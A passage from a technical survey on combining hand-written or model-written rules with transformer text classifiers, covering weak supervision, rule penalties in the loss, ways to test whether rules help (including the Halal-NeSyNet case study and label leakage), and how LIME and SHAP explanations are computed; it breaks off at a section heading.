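Writing good rules takes an expert who can also program, so researchers have used language models to write them. In *ScriptoriumWS* (2025), code-generating models write the labelling functions, with promising results compared with human-written ones. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (Lam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents EXPONA, a system in which GPT-4.1 writes up to 20 keyword rules for a task. Keyword rules miss a lot, such as a restaurant review complaining that the place is closed to the public despite the opening hours on its door. EXPONA therefore adds small classifiers that learn from a few hand-labelled texts and abstain when their confidence is low. It discards the weakest rules and classifiers, and Snorkel combines the rest.

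Lam and colleagues compared EXPONA with a network that learned only from the same hand-labelled texts, about 1.5% of each dataset. EXPONA did better on ten of eleven datasets and tied on the other, with a median gain of 2.2 points of F1. The largest gain, 15.7 points, was on YouTube comments, which had only 18 labelled examples. The final classifier was a small network rather than a fine-tuned transformer, so the margins may not carry over to transformers. Two of EXPONA's three types of source are also trained classifiers rather than rules that a person can read.

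Language models also write bad rules. In *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data*, Li, Gilad and colleagues (2025) found one that labels a text message "not spam" if it contains any of ten words, including "call", "message" and "buy". Spammers often use these words. Their tool, RuleCleaner, repairs such rules by adding conditions until the rules fit a few dozen hand-labelled texts. For example, one rule labelled product reviews containing "star" as positive, and RuleCleaner changed it to label those containing "one star" as negative. The repairs improved the labels on eight of nine datasets with model-written rules.

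They also asked GPT-4o to label the texts directly, without rules. This was the most accurate method on six of seven datasets. On the seventh, about interactions between chemicals and proteins, GPT-4o scored 27.4%, compared with 37.9% for the repaired rules. The experiment cost $254.42. A builder who can afford direct labelling may not need rules for accuracy, but would lose the readable reason for each training label.

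In *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a language model decides whether each model-written, plain-English rule applies to a text, and a logistic regression weights the answers. The method does not train a transformer on these answers, so it is closer to the rule features described earlier. It also needs the language model for every new text.

### A few clean labels

Weak supervision may owe much of its apparent success to human labels. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out that methods supposed to learn from rules alone often use thousands of hand-labelled validation examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training. They tested five methods on eight datasets. Without the hand-labelled examples, the methods barely improved on the labels the rules had produced.

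Zhu and colleagues then used the clean labels for training instead. With about ten examples per class, RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, matched or beat one of the best weak-supervision methods on most of the classification datasets. A builder can also train on the rules' labels first and then on the clean ones, but once there were 50 clean examples per class, the first step added less than 1% on six of the eight datasets. Clean labels were also more effective than rules in ASTRA's spam experiments, where training on 69 labelled messages gave an F1 of 93.3% and the 73 rules alone gave 48.4%.

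Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, reply that these datasets were too easy. They measured how many clean labels a transformer needs to do as well without the rules as with them. It needed fewer than 200 on four of six older datasets, which supports Zhu and colleagues. It needed more than 1,000 on two harder datasets, bank queries in 77 categories and Amazon reviews in 31.

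Better rules raise the number further. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the rules for the chemical-protein task with help from a neuroscience student, which increased their precision from 55% to 63%. The number of clean labels needed to match them on F1 rose from 800 to about 1,600. With the new rules and a majority vote, the accuracies (in %) were:

| Clean labels | Clean labels only | Rules, then clean labels | Gain |
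|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50.4 | 62.5 | 12.1 |
| 200 | 58.5 | 68.5 | 10.0 |
| 401 | 68.4 | 72.6 | 4.2 |
| 803 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,607 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 0.4 |

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. A thousand labels over 77 kinds of bank query is 13 per class, close to the ten that Zhu and colleagues found sufficient. The chemical-protein task is a stronger counterexample to that finding, because 800 labels over ten classes is 80 per class. These label counts also leave out some of the human work behind the rules. Zhang and colleagues consulted 250 clean examples while writing the Amazon rules, and a fair comparison would let the transformer train on those too.

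This suggests labelling 10 to 50 texts per class before writing any rules, since testing requires some clean labels anyway. Rules are more likely to be worth the effort if there are many classes or labelling requires a scarce expert. Rules are also easier to reuse. Zhang and colleagues translated Chinese and Japanese voice-assistant requests into English so they could apply their English rules, and it again took over 1,000 clean labels to match the rules' performance.

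### Logic in the loss

Rules that test predicted labels, such as the one linking *engine failure* to *emergency landing*, can't label a text on their own. They can still influence training if the loss includes a penalty for predictions that break them.

Rule distillation, an early method, also uses a teacher. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) repeatedly adjust a network's predictions to follow the rules more closely and use the result as a teacher. The network then learns to match both the teacher and the human labels. Their rule for film reviews was that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the sentiment of B.

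Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) could not confirm the benefit in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*. Results varied so much between training runs that a few runs could be misleading, and over many runs distillation was ineffective. Switching to ELMo, a pre-trained language model older than BERT, helped significantly without any rules. In the ASTRA experiments, Hu and colleagues' method averaged 75.2% over the six datasets, compared with 74.9% for training on the hand-labelled data alone.

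Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, put the rule directly into the loss. They treat the network's scores as independent probabilities, calculate the probability that the labels satisfy the rule, and take its negative logarithm. If the score for *engine failure* is 0.8 and the score for *emergency landing* is 0.3, the probability that the first label applies and the second doesn't, which would break the rule, is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The probability of satisfying the rule is therefore 0.44, and the loss is −ln(0.44), or about 0.82.

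### NASP-T

NASP-T, the system by Al Machot and Al Machot for classifying ASRS reports, uses a simpler penalty. Besides the rules taken from label statistics, it has some based on knowledge of aviation. Each rule has the form "a implies b" and a weight ω between 0 and 1. With scores p_a and p_b, the violation is:

v = max(0, p_a − p_b)

There is no penalty as long as b scores at least as high as a. The program averages v over the reports, multiplies it by ω, averages over the rules, and multiplies the result by a loss weight β that sets how much the rules matter overall. It then adds this to the ordinary classification loss. For one report and one rule, with p_a = 0.8, p_b = 0.3, ω = 0.85 and β = 0.5:

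penalty = 0.5 × 0.85 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.2125

Training can reduce this penalty by raising the score for *emergency landing* or by lowering the score for *engine failure*. The formula treats the two equally, but lowering the score for *engine failure* could make the system miss a real engine failure, so the classification loss has to prevent that.

NASP-T also uses the rules to create extra training data. When a training report breaks a rule by having label a but not label b, the program adds a copy of the report with b added, whatever the rule's weight. This enlarges the training set by 10–15%. However, the copies carry labels that the annotators had not given, even when the report describes a real exception to the rule, such as an engine that failed on the ground.

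The original report stays in the training set, so the transformer gets the same text both with and without the label. If both copies counted equally, the best score for the label would be 0.5. But NASP-T's classification loss gives extra weight to the presence of rare labels. If a label is absent from nine reports for each one that has it, its presence counts nine times as much as its absence. The best score for the duplicated text would then be 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9, so the invented label would largely override the annotators' decision to leave it out.

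Al Machot and Al Machot trained both of their transformers with and without the rules. Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels, so common labels dominate it, while macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the individual labels.

| Model | Loss weight β | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 | Rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | no rules | 0.632 | 0.589 | 323 |
| DistilBERT | 0.1 | 0.629 | 0.587 | 332 |
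| DistilBERT | 0.5 | 0.630 | 0.589 | 101 |
| DistilBERT | 0.9 | 0.632 | 0.588 | 44 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | no rules | 0.506 | 0.448 | 1,159 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.1 | 0.548 | 0.487 | 797 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.067 | 0 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.9 | 0.296 | 0.073 | 0 |

For DistilBERT, the strongest penalty removed 86% of the violations with almost no change in F1. This is useful if consistency between labels is valuable in itself, but it didn't make the classifier more accurate. All the runs with a penalty also used the extra training data, so the table doesn't separate their effects. However, with the extra data and a weak penalty (β = 0.1), violations rose slightly, from 323 to 332, so the reduction with stronger penalties probably came from the penalty.

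DeBERTa-v3 improved on every measure at β = 0.1. At β = 0.5, its predictions broke no rules, but its macro-F1 fell to 0.067, making it useless as a classifier. A classifier can easily avoid breaking the engine-failure rule by never predicting *engine failure* or by predicting *emergency landing* for every flight.

### Measuring compliance

A count of violations can therefore fall for the wrong reason. Al Machot and Al Machot define a violation rate that corrects for how often the rule is relevant:

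violation rate = predictions with a but not b ÷ predictions with a

Suppose a classifier predicts *engine failure* for 100 reports and omits *emergency landing* from 10 of them. After training with a penalty, it predicts *engine failure* for only 50 and omits *emergency landing* from 5. The number of violations has halved, but the classifier still breaks the rule in 10% of the reports where it predicts *engine failure*. The NASP-T results give violations per report instead of this rate, so they don't show whether DistilBERT added conclusions or dropped premises. Its steady F1 makes a large loss of correct premises unlikely. Calculating the rate for the annotators' own labels also helps. If those labels break a rule in 15% of cases, a classifier that never breaks it is probably wrong about some flights.

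A training penalty of zero doesn't guarantee that the system's output will follow the rules. NASP-T uses a separate threshold for each label. If the thresholds were 0.5 for *engine failure* and 0.7 for *emergency landing*, and both labels scored 0.6, the penalty would be zero, but the system would break the rule by outputting *engine failure* without *emergency landing*. A low penalty on the training reports also may not carry over to new ones.

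Weak supervision gives even less assurance that the classifier follows the rules, because the method relies partly on departing from them. Zhu and colleagues found that early in training, RoBERTa agreed more with the correct labels than with the rules' labels, even though it was trained only on the rules' labels. With further training, it increasingly fitted the rules' mistakes. Versions of the network with much less pre-training fitted the mistakes sooner. A builder who stops training when the classifier is most accurate is therefore deliberately leaving some of the rules' labels unlearned.

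The builder has to run the rules and the transformer on new texts and compare their outputs. If 200 reports contain both "smoke" and "cockpit" and the transformer marks 188 of them as urgent, it follows the original aviation rule in 94% of cases. Someone should then read the other 12. If those reports only deny that there was smoke, the transformer has improved on the rule. If they describe real smoke, the builder can add training examples or restore the rule as an override.

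## Testing whether the rules improve the system

A builder should test whether the rules improve the system before computing any explanation, because explaining how a hybrid uses its rules is of little use if the transformer does as well without them. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes thirteen ways of coupling language models with rules, and in some of its own measurements the model alone matched or beat the hybrid. A low rule violation rate shows that the system follows the rules, but not that the rules make it more accurate.

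In *Halal-NeSyNet*, Fauzan, Nursyifa and Surya (2026) ran most of the necessary tests on a hybrid system that checks food ingredients, and they reported several results that count against their design.

### The clause-scope problem

Halal-NeSyNet uses a product's ingredient list to classify it as halal (permitted under Islamic dietary law), non-halal or doubtful. The hard cases involve additives such as the emulsifier E471, which manufacturers can make from plant or animal fat. The additive counts as halal only if the list gives an acceptable origin in the same clause. In "bakery shortening (certified plant-based palm oil), emulsifier: E471", "plant-based" describes the shortening and the origin of the E471 is unknown, so the product is doubtful. A classifier that only counts words can't distinguish this list from one in which the E471 is plant-based.

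A rule engine splits the list into clauses and searches them for 50 additive codes and several lists of phrases. It then takes the first of these steps that applies:

1. If it finds a forbidden ingredient, or an animal origin for an additive that could be either, the product is non-halal.
2. If the product has a halal, vegan or vegetarian tag, it is halal.
3. If an additive that could be either has no acceptable origin in its own clause, the product is doubtful.
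4. Otherwise, the product is halal.

The engine also records what it found as 16 rule features:

| Features | What they record |
|---|---|
| 2 flags | A halal tag; a vegan or vegetarian tag |
| 3 counts | Forbidden additive codes; clauses with a forbidden ingredient; clauses with a harmless phrase that resembles one, such as "ginger beer" |
| 3 counts | Clauses with an either-origin additive whose origin is missing, acceptable or animal |
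| 2 counts | Doubtful additive codes; safe additive codes |
| 5 flags | Particular groups of additives, such as gelatine or glycerol |
| 1 number | The length of the list, in clauses |

The transformer is DistilBERT. A small network turns the 16 features into four lists of numbers, called queries. In cross-attention, the program compares each query with DistilBERT's numbers for every token, converts the similarities into weights that sum to 1, and averages the tokens' numbers with those weights. The rule features can thus shift attention to particular words, such as an E471 with no stated origin. Nothing in the training gives any query a specific job, though. A learned gate g, with values between 0 and 1, mixes the result with DistilBERT's own summary of the text:

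mixture = g × text summary + (1 − g) × attention output

The final classifier receives this mixture, the attention output and a processed copy of the rule features.

The benchmark has 3,199 ingredient lists, of which only 277 come from real products in Open Food Facts, a public database. Fauzan and colleagues generated the other 2,922 from ten templates, often putting a misleading origin in a neighbouring clause. The rule engine labelled all of them.

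### The same splits and several seeds

The first test compares the rules alone, the transformer alone and the hybrid on the same texts. It needs several runs because the result of training depends on a random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the network's starting weights. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On one small task, accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points. On another, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, but two runs still gave different answers to about 5% of the questions.

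Fauzan and colleagues used five seeds, each with a new split of the data and 480 test lists. In the results below, "false halal" is the share of non-halal and doubtful lists that a model classified as halal, which is the dangerous error. TF-IDF represents a text by its word counts, with more weight on words that are rare in other texts.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | False halal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, TF-IDF | 86.25 ± 1.39 | 21.73 |
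| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 86.62 ± 1.45 | 13.42 |
| Gradient boosting, TF-IDF | 86.71 ± 1.45 | 15.24 |
| DistilBERT | 93.71 ± 0.35 | 6.58 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF + rule features | 94.54 ± 0.85 | 3.46 |
| Gradient boosting, TF-IDF + rule features | 96.25 ± 1.24 | 3.81 |
| Halal-NeSyNet | 97.04 ± 0.34 | 4.68 |

The hybrid beat DistilBERT on all five seeds, by an average of 3.34 points (95% interval 2.93 to 3.75). Some of this lead comes from the design of the test. Fauzan and colleagues altered many of the texts after computing the rule features, to imitate scanning errors and unfamiliar vocabulary. In 22% of the lists, for example, they replaced phrases about origin with obscure synonyms, so that "porcine lard fat" became "suidae adipose". DistilBERT received only the altered text, while the hybrid also had features computed from the original. The hybrid also accepted longer texts,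 160 tokens instead of 96, with the clauses marked.

The table's most important omission is a row for the rules alone. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows why such a row is useful. In this benchmark, language models classify court decisions, and Ovcharov compared them with a scan that only looks for the name of a class near the start of the text. The scan identified the form of Dutch decisions with 96% accuracy, whereas always giving the most common answer would score 50%. On the equivalent Polish task, the scan scored 66%, and none of nine language models beat it by more than seven points.

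### A simple classifier with the same rule features

If a hybrid beats a transformer, the gain may come from the rules rather than the network that combines them with the transformer. To check, the builder can give the same rule features to a simple classifier. With gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, adding the 16 features to the word counts raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points to 96.25%.

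Replacing gradient boosting with Halal-NeSyNet raised accuracy by only another 0.59 points on average, with a 95% interval from −1.11 to +2.28. Halal-NeSyNet was more accurate on three of the five seeds. The two models were compared seed by seed, so that an easy or hard split affects both, and the figures come from a rerun in which gradient boosting did slightly better than in the table. Gradient boosting also produced fewer false halal classifications and used a small fraction of the computing power. Fauzan and colleagues conclude that the rule features account for most of the improvement over the text-only models. A classifier with the 16 features and no words would have tested this more directly.

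Another way to find out what a component contributes is an ablation, in which the builder removes the component and trains the system again. Halal-NeSyNet's loss included a penalty meant to prevent false halals. For a list that is not halal, with logits z, it was:

penalty = α × max(0, z_halal − z_correct + 0.5)²

Here α is 0.65 for non-halal lists and 0.40 for doubtful ones. If a doubtful list has a logit of 1.2 for "doubtful" and 1.0 for "halal", the answer is right, but the margin is 0.2, which is 0.3 below 0.5. The penalty is therefore 0.40 × 0.3² = 0.036.

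Removing the penalty raised accuracy from 97.04% to 97.54% and lowered false halals from 4.68% to 4.59%. The full model was not more accurate than the version without the penalty on any of the five seeds. Fauzan and colleagues fixed the values of α in advance, so the full model might do better with tuned values.

Their other ablation is harder to interpret because it changed three things at once. They removed the cross-attention, shortened the input and removed the clause markers, and accuracy fell by 1.29 points compared with the version without the penalty.

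### The cases that the rules decide

The next test splits the results by whether a rule fired on the input. This requires saving the prediction for every text, which takes almost no space. Fauzan and colleagues didn't save theirs, so they couldn't report how well Halal-NeSyNet did on the 277 real products.

Suppose the builder of the aviation classifier tests it on 1,000 reports and the smoke rule fires on 100 of them. In the hybrid, the rule overrides the transformer. The builder has also retrained the transformer on extra rule-labelled reports. All the counts are invented. A report is "fixed" if only the hybrid gets it right and "broken" if only the original transformer does.

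| Reports | Transformer alone: right | Hybrid: right | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires (100) | 92 | 85 | 5 | 12 |
| Rule doesn't fire (900) | 810 | 828 | 40 | 22 |
| All (1,000) | 902 | 913 | 45 | 34 |

Overall accuracy rises from 90.2% to 91.3%, but it falls from 92% to 85% on the reports the rule decides. The whole gain comes from the retrained transformer. If the new transformer is also right on 92 of those 100 reports, the builder could drop the override and get 920 reports right instead of 913.

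The total is misleading here because the builder made two changes at once. If the transformer had stayed the same, the override would have lowered accuracy by 0.1 × (0.92 − 0.85), or 0.7 points, and the total would have shown the loss. Similarly, when the builder adds several rules at once, gains from the good ones can hide the loss from a bad one.

A second table compares the rule with the original transformer on the 100 covered reports:

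| | Transformer right | Transformer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 80 | 5 |
| Rule wrong | 12 | 3 |

The rule marks all of these reports as urgent, so its 12 losses are false alarms and its 5 wins are urgent reports that the transformer missed. A safety analyst might well accept the 12 false alarms to catch those 5 reports, even though accuracy falls.

The difference could also be due to chance. McNemar's test, which Ovcharov uses to compare language models, is based only on the 17 reports where either the rule or the transformer is right, but not both. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 would occur about 14% of the time. Before removing the rule, the builder should therefore collect more reports that it covers.

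A few broken cases are normal even without a real change to the system. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, retrained BERT and changed only the random seed. On four language tasks, between 2.3% and 4.2% of answers went from right to wrong, although overall accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. In the example, 22 of the 900 reports broke, which is 2.4%, so the rules may not have caused them to break.

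When a system has many rules, its builder can test each one separately. *Enoki* (2026), a system that detects unsupported statements in text, has a library of 35 rules. Its developers ran the system on the same sentences with and without each candidate rule. They kept a rule only if it improved the score on two random samples and lowered precision by no more than 0.75 points on either. This test removes rules that suit only one sample, but it can also reject a useful rule if another rule already covers the same cases.

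### Inputs of a kind held out from training

A random split puts very similar texts in the training and test sets, especially if they come from templates. A harder test leaves a whole kind of input out of the training set, such as aviation reports about one aircraft type or all reports from cabin crew. Fauzan and colleagues trained on nine of their ten templates plus the real products, tested on the tenth, and repeated this for every template. The ± figures show the spread across templates.

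| Model | Random split (%) | Unseen template (%) | Worst to best template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | 86.62 | 78.35 ± 11.92 | 57.8 to 98.9 |
| DistilBERT | 93.71 | 86.85 ± 14.89 | 59.5 to 98.0 |
| Gradient boosting + rule features | 96.25 | 86.70 ± 5.50 | 77.8 to 97.3 |
| Logistic regression + rule features | 94.54 | 91.11 ± 2.88 | 87.1 to 94.4 |
| Halal-NeSyNet | 97.04 | 90.87 ± 11.76 | 64.6 to 98.7 |

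The rules helped the transformer here. Halal-NeSyNet beat DistilBERT on nine of the ten templates, by 4.0 points on average. It also beat logistic regression with the rule features on seven templates, but two failures brought its average down to the same level. When the gelatine template was new, it called 68.1% of the halal lists non-halal. When the ginger-beer template was new, it called 66.3% of the doubtful lists halal, compared with 4.5% for logistic regression. Someone approving food for a halal warehouse would probably prefer logistic regression, whose worst result was 87.1%.

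The features in this test still came from the unaltered text, so the test measures how well the models handle new templates when the rule engine reads every list perfectly. The rule engine wouldn't do that on real packaging.

A model's score also depends on how much the test data differs from its training data. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) describes a milder test of a model that explains formal verification results. The model was trained on three of the four templates in each category, so it had seen every category, and its score fell from 90.0% to 82.4% on the fourth template.

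### Texts that differ only in what the rule is about

A model can also score well by relying on words that merely tend to accompany the right answer. To check for this, the builder writes small groups of texts that differ only in the detail the rule concerns. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls such a group a contrast set and counts a model as consistent on it only if every answer is right. For the smoke rule, a set might contain "smoke filled the cockpit", "smoke filled the flight deck" and "there was no smoke in the cockpit". The first two should get the same label, and the third should get a different one if nothing else in the report is urgent.

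Fauzan and colleagues made 180 groups of three ingredient lists. The lists in each group differ only in the stated origin of one additive, which makes one list halal, one non-halal and one doubtful. Logistic regression on word counts classified 71.9% of the lists correctly but got all three right in only 26.0% of the groups. Halal-NeSyNet got all three right in 99.7% of the groups.

DistilBERT, without any rules, was consistent on 97.7%. It had therefore learned from examples to match each origin with its own clause, which is the problem the rules address. The rules made more difference on unfamiliar templates, where DistilBERT's consistency fell to 79.6% and Halal-NeSyNet's to 92.4%. These are averages over only six templates, and the results vary a lot between them.

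### Labels that come from the rules

The same engine produced Halal-NeSyNet's labels and its rule features, a limitation that Fauzan and colleagues acknowledge and that affects all of its scores. The four steps that define a label use almost the same counts and flags that the hybrid receives as input. An accuracy of 97.04% therefore means that the hybrid agrees with the engine on that share of the lists. If the engine's answer is correct by definition, the builder could use the engine alone.

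No certification body has checked the rules, so the engine's labels may be wrong, and the score measures only how often a model agrees with them. Suppose halal auditors would accept the engine's label on 90% of the lists. A model that agrees with the engine on 97% could then have a true accuracy anywhere from 87% to 93%. Whenever the model corrected one of the engine's mistakes, the benchmark would count the correction as an error.

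This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the label. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) distinguishes direct leakage, where the label itself is an input, from indirect leakage, where inputs carry it in another form. Leakage is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) found reviews of errors in 17 scientific fields, and every review reported leakage. The errors affected 329 papers.

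A reader can often spot the problem by checking how a study made its labels and whether any of the same information is in the input. If the study doesn't say, Hagmann and Riezler (2021), in *False perfection in machine prediction*, offer a statistical test. It uses a generalised additive model, which fits a separate curve f to each feature and adds up the results:

prediction = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

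1. Look for the smallest set of features with which this model reproduces the labels almost perfectly.
2. Add the other features. If their curves are flat at zero, the first set probably defines the labels.

Hagmann and Riezler tried it on data for finding earlier patents relevant to a new one. The labels came from three kinds of citation, which were also among the inputs. Text similarity was a useful predictor without the citations, but its curves went flat when they were included. A neural network trained on all the features had an F1 of 100%. After training without the citations, it reached 75.9%, which measures how much the other features can do. When Hagmann and Riezler instead kept the first network and set the citations to zero in the test data, its F1 was 0%, which shows how far that network depended on them.

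Even a retrained model's score needs to be compared with a baseline. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, predicted a liver score that doctors calculate from a single blood measurement, bilirubin. A network with bilirubin among its inputs was 97% accurate, and one trained without it was 76% accurate. But the correct score was 0 in about 76% of cases, so a program that always answered 0 would have been as accurate as the network trained without bilirubin.

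For text, the builder can remove words that might give away the label. When Ovcharov masked the class names in the court decisions, the keyword scan's accuracy on Dutch decisions fell from 96% to 51%. One language model fell from 100% to 52% on the same task, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost only 0.1 points. The scan can show that the text contains the answer, but masking is needed to show whether a particular model relies on it. For a table of features, *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (2026) recommends training a small decision tree on one column at a time. A column that predicts the label almost perfectly on its own is suspect. In that study's data, even whether zero was written as "0" or "0.0" was worth checking.

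The best remedy is a test set that people label without seeing the rules' output. The choice of labels can reverse a result. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) classified social-media posts by whether the writer was distressed, first using features of writing style and then adding features based on the words themselves. Adding the word features lowered macro-F1 from 70.1% to 61.7% on Twitter posts that people had labelled, but raised it from 50.4% to 56.7% on posts labelled automatically according to whether the author had reported a mental-health diagnosis.

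## Computing LIME and SHAP explanations for text

LIME and SHAP both explain a prediction by removing parts of the text and recording how the classifier's score changes. In the aviation example, the transformer's scores were 0.9 with both "smoke" and "cockpit", 0.6 with only "smoke", 0.2 with only "cockpit" and 0.1 with neither. Deleting "smoke" lowers the score by 0.7 when "cockpit" is present and by 0.5 when it is absent, but each method assigns "smoke" a single number.

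### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". The method imitates the classifier with a linear model that only needs to be accurate for texts similar to the one in question. For a text with d different words, it works as follows:

1. Pick a random number s from 1 to d, then delete s randomly chosen words from the text.
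2. Run the classifier on this altered copy and record its score.
3. Give the copy a weight that is higher the closer it is to the original.
4. Repeat these steps thousands of times.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which words are present. Each word's coefficient is its LIME score.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the goal as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

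L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the classifier, g is the linear model, z is an altered copy, and z′ is that copy written as a list of ones for present words and zeros for absent ones. The weight π(z) makes errors count more on copies closer to the original text. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and for text it rules out explanations with more than K words. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so the original algorithm first picks K words with Lasso, a regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those words by least squares.

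Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what the standard software does at each step. If a copy keeps a share u of the different words, its weight is:

π = exp(−(1 − √u)² / (2ν²))

The default width ν is 0.25. A copy that keeps 90% of the words has a weight of 0.98, one that keeps half has 0.50, and one that keeps 10% has 0.02. The weight depends only on the number of deleted words, so a copy without "smoke" has the same weight as a copy without "the".

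LIME's documentation lists the text explainer's current defaults as 5,000 copies, ten words in the explanation, and a kernel width of 25. That width is equivalent to 0.25 on unscaled distances, because the code multiplies distances by 100. The linear model is a ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, the penalty is negligible with 5,000 copies of a text that has a few dozen different words.

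In the aviation example, there are only four versions of the text. If all four have equal weight, a word's coefficient is the average score with the word minus the average score without it:

smoke = (0.6 + 0.9)/2 − (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6

cockpit = (0.2 + 0.9)/2 − (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.2

The intercept is 0.05, so the linear model predicts 0.05 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.85 for the full report, while the transformer gave 0.9. The software also returns R², the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model reproduces. Here R² is 0.98. The documentation for ELI5, another explanation library, advises against trusting an explanation if the linear model fits badly.

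Ribeiro and colleagues show how such scores can expose a bad classifier. Their classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message header that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism". The test set had the same pattern, so accuracy alone couldn't reveal the problem.

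### Shapley values

SHAP starts from an empty text and adds the words one at a time, crediting each word with the change in the score when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. With two words, there are two:

| Order | Credit to "smoke" | Credit to "cockpit" |
|---|---|---|
| "smoke" first | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "cockpit" first | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
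| Average | 0.6 | 0.2 |

For M words, the Shapley value of word i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of words other than word i. v(S) is the classifier's score when only the words in S are present, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of all word orderings in which exactly the words in S come before word i. For a two-word text, it is always 1/2, as in the table.

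Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply these values to classifiers. They consider all explanations that add up one score per feature, which includes LIME's, and ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the base value, which is the score with every feature removed, plus all the feature scores equals the classifier's output. In the example, 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9.
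- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- Consistency: if the classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much as before, whatever other words are present, the word's score doesn't fall.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have all three properties. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency, or both. The linear model above breaks local accuracy because it predicts 0.85 for a report that scores 0.9.

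The proof assumes that v is fixed, but a builder has to decide what the classifier's score "with only these words" means. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected output given the known features. This is hard to calculate, so in practice the software substitutes other values for the missing features. For text, the SHAP documentation describes using a single masked copy, with no averaging. Two builders who mask words differently can therefore get different SHAP values for the same prediction, and the theorem applies to both.

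### Kernel SHAP and the partition explainer

Kernel SHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, finds Shapley values with a weighted linear regression, like LIME. It has no complexity penalty, and the weight of a copy with |z′| of its M words present is:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose |z′| words from M. The formula divides by zero for the empty and the full text, so their weights are infinite and the linear model has to match the classifier exactly on both. In the aviation example, this fixes the base value at 0.1 and makes the two word scores sum to 0.8. "Smoke" alone adds 0.5 to the base value and "cockpit" alone adds 0.1, for a total of 0.6, which is 0.2 less than the required sum. Both one-word copies have the same weight, so least squares splits the missing 0.2 equally and gives scores of 0.6 for "smoke" and 0.2 for "cockpit",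 which are the Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP weights copies differently from LIME, which gives a copy more weight the more words it keeps. For a four-word text, Kernel SHAP gives a weight of 0.25 to a copy with one or three words and 0.125 to a copy with two. It therefore relies heavily on the classifier's scores for single words, even though the classifier was trained on whole reports.

A long text has too many combinations to try, so Kernel SHAP samples them. The SHAP documentation gives a default of 2M + 2,048 evaluations. Since version 0.47.0, the program also keeps only ten features by default. The scores must still sum to the full difference from the base value, so any credit the other features would have had goes to those ten.

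The partition explainer makes fewer classifier calls by grouping neighbouring tokens in a tree, with the whole text at the top, smaller groups below, and single tokens at the bottom. At the first split, it runs the classifier on the left part alone, the right part alone, both, and neither. It divides the credit between the parts by averaging over the two orders of adding them, as the table above does for two words. It then splits each part in the same way, with and without the rest of the text. The results are Owen values, a version of Shapley values for contributors who belong to groups.

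The grouping can change the scores. Suppose a rule requires the words "smoke", "flight" and "deck", and the text is "Smoke filled the flight deck". Ordinary Shapley values give each of these words 1/3. If the first split separates "smoke filled the" from "flight deck", each part gets 0.5. "Smoke" keeps its part's 0.5, while "flight" and "deck" get 0.25 each, so the total for "flight deck" falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

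If the program runs out of calls before it reaches single tokens, the credit stays with a group of tokens. The SHAP documentation example *Partition explainer* describes this as common and suitable for text, where credit for a run of neighbouring tokens makes sense. Group credit is less helpful if "smoke filled the" gets 0.5 and an analyst wants to know whether the rule depends on "smoke" or "filled".

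### The cost in classifier calls

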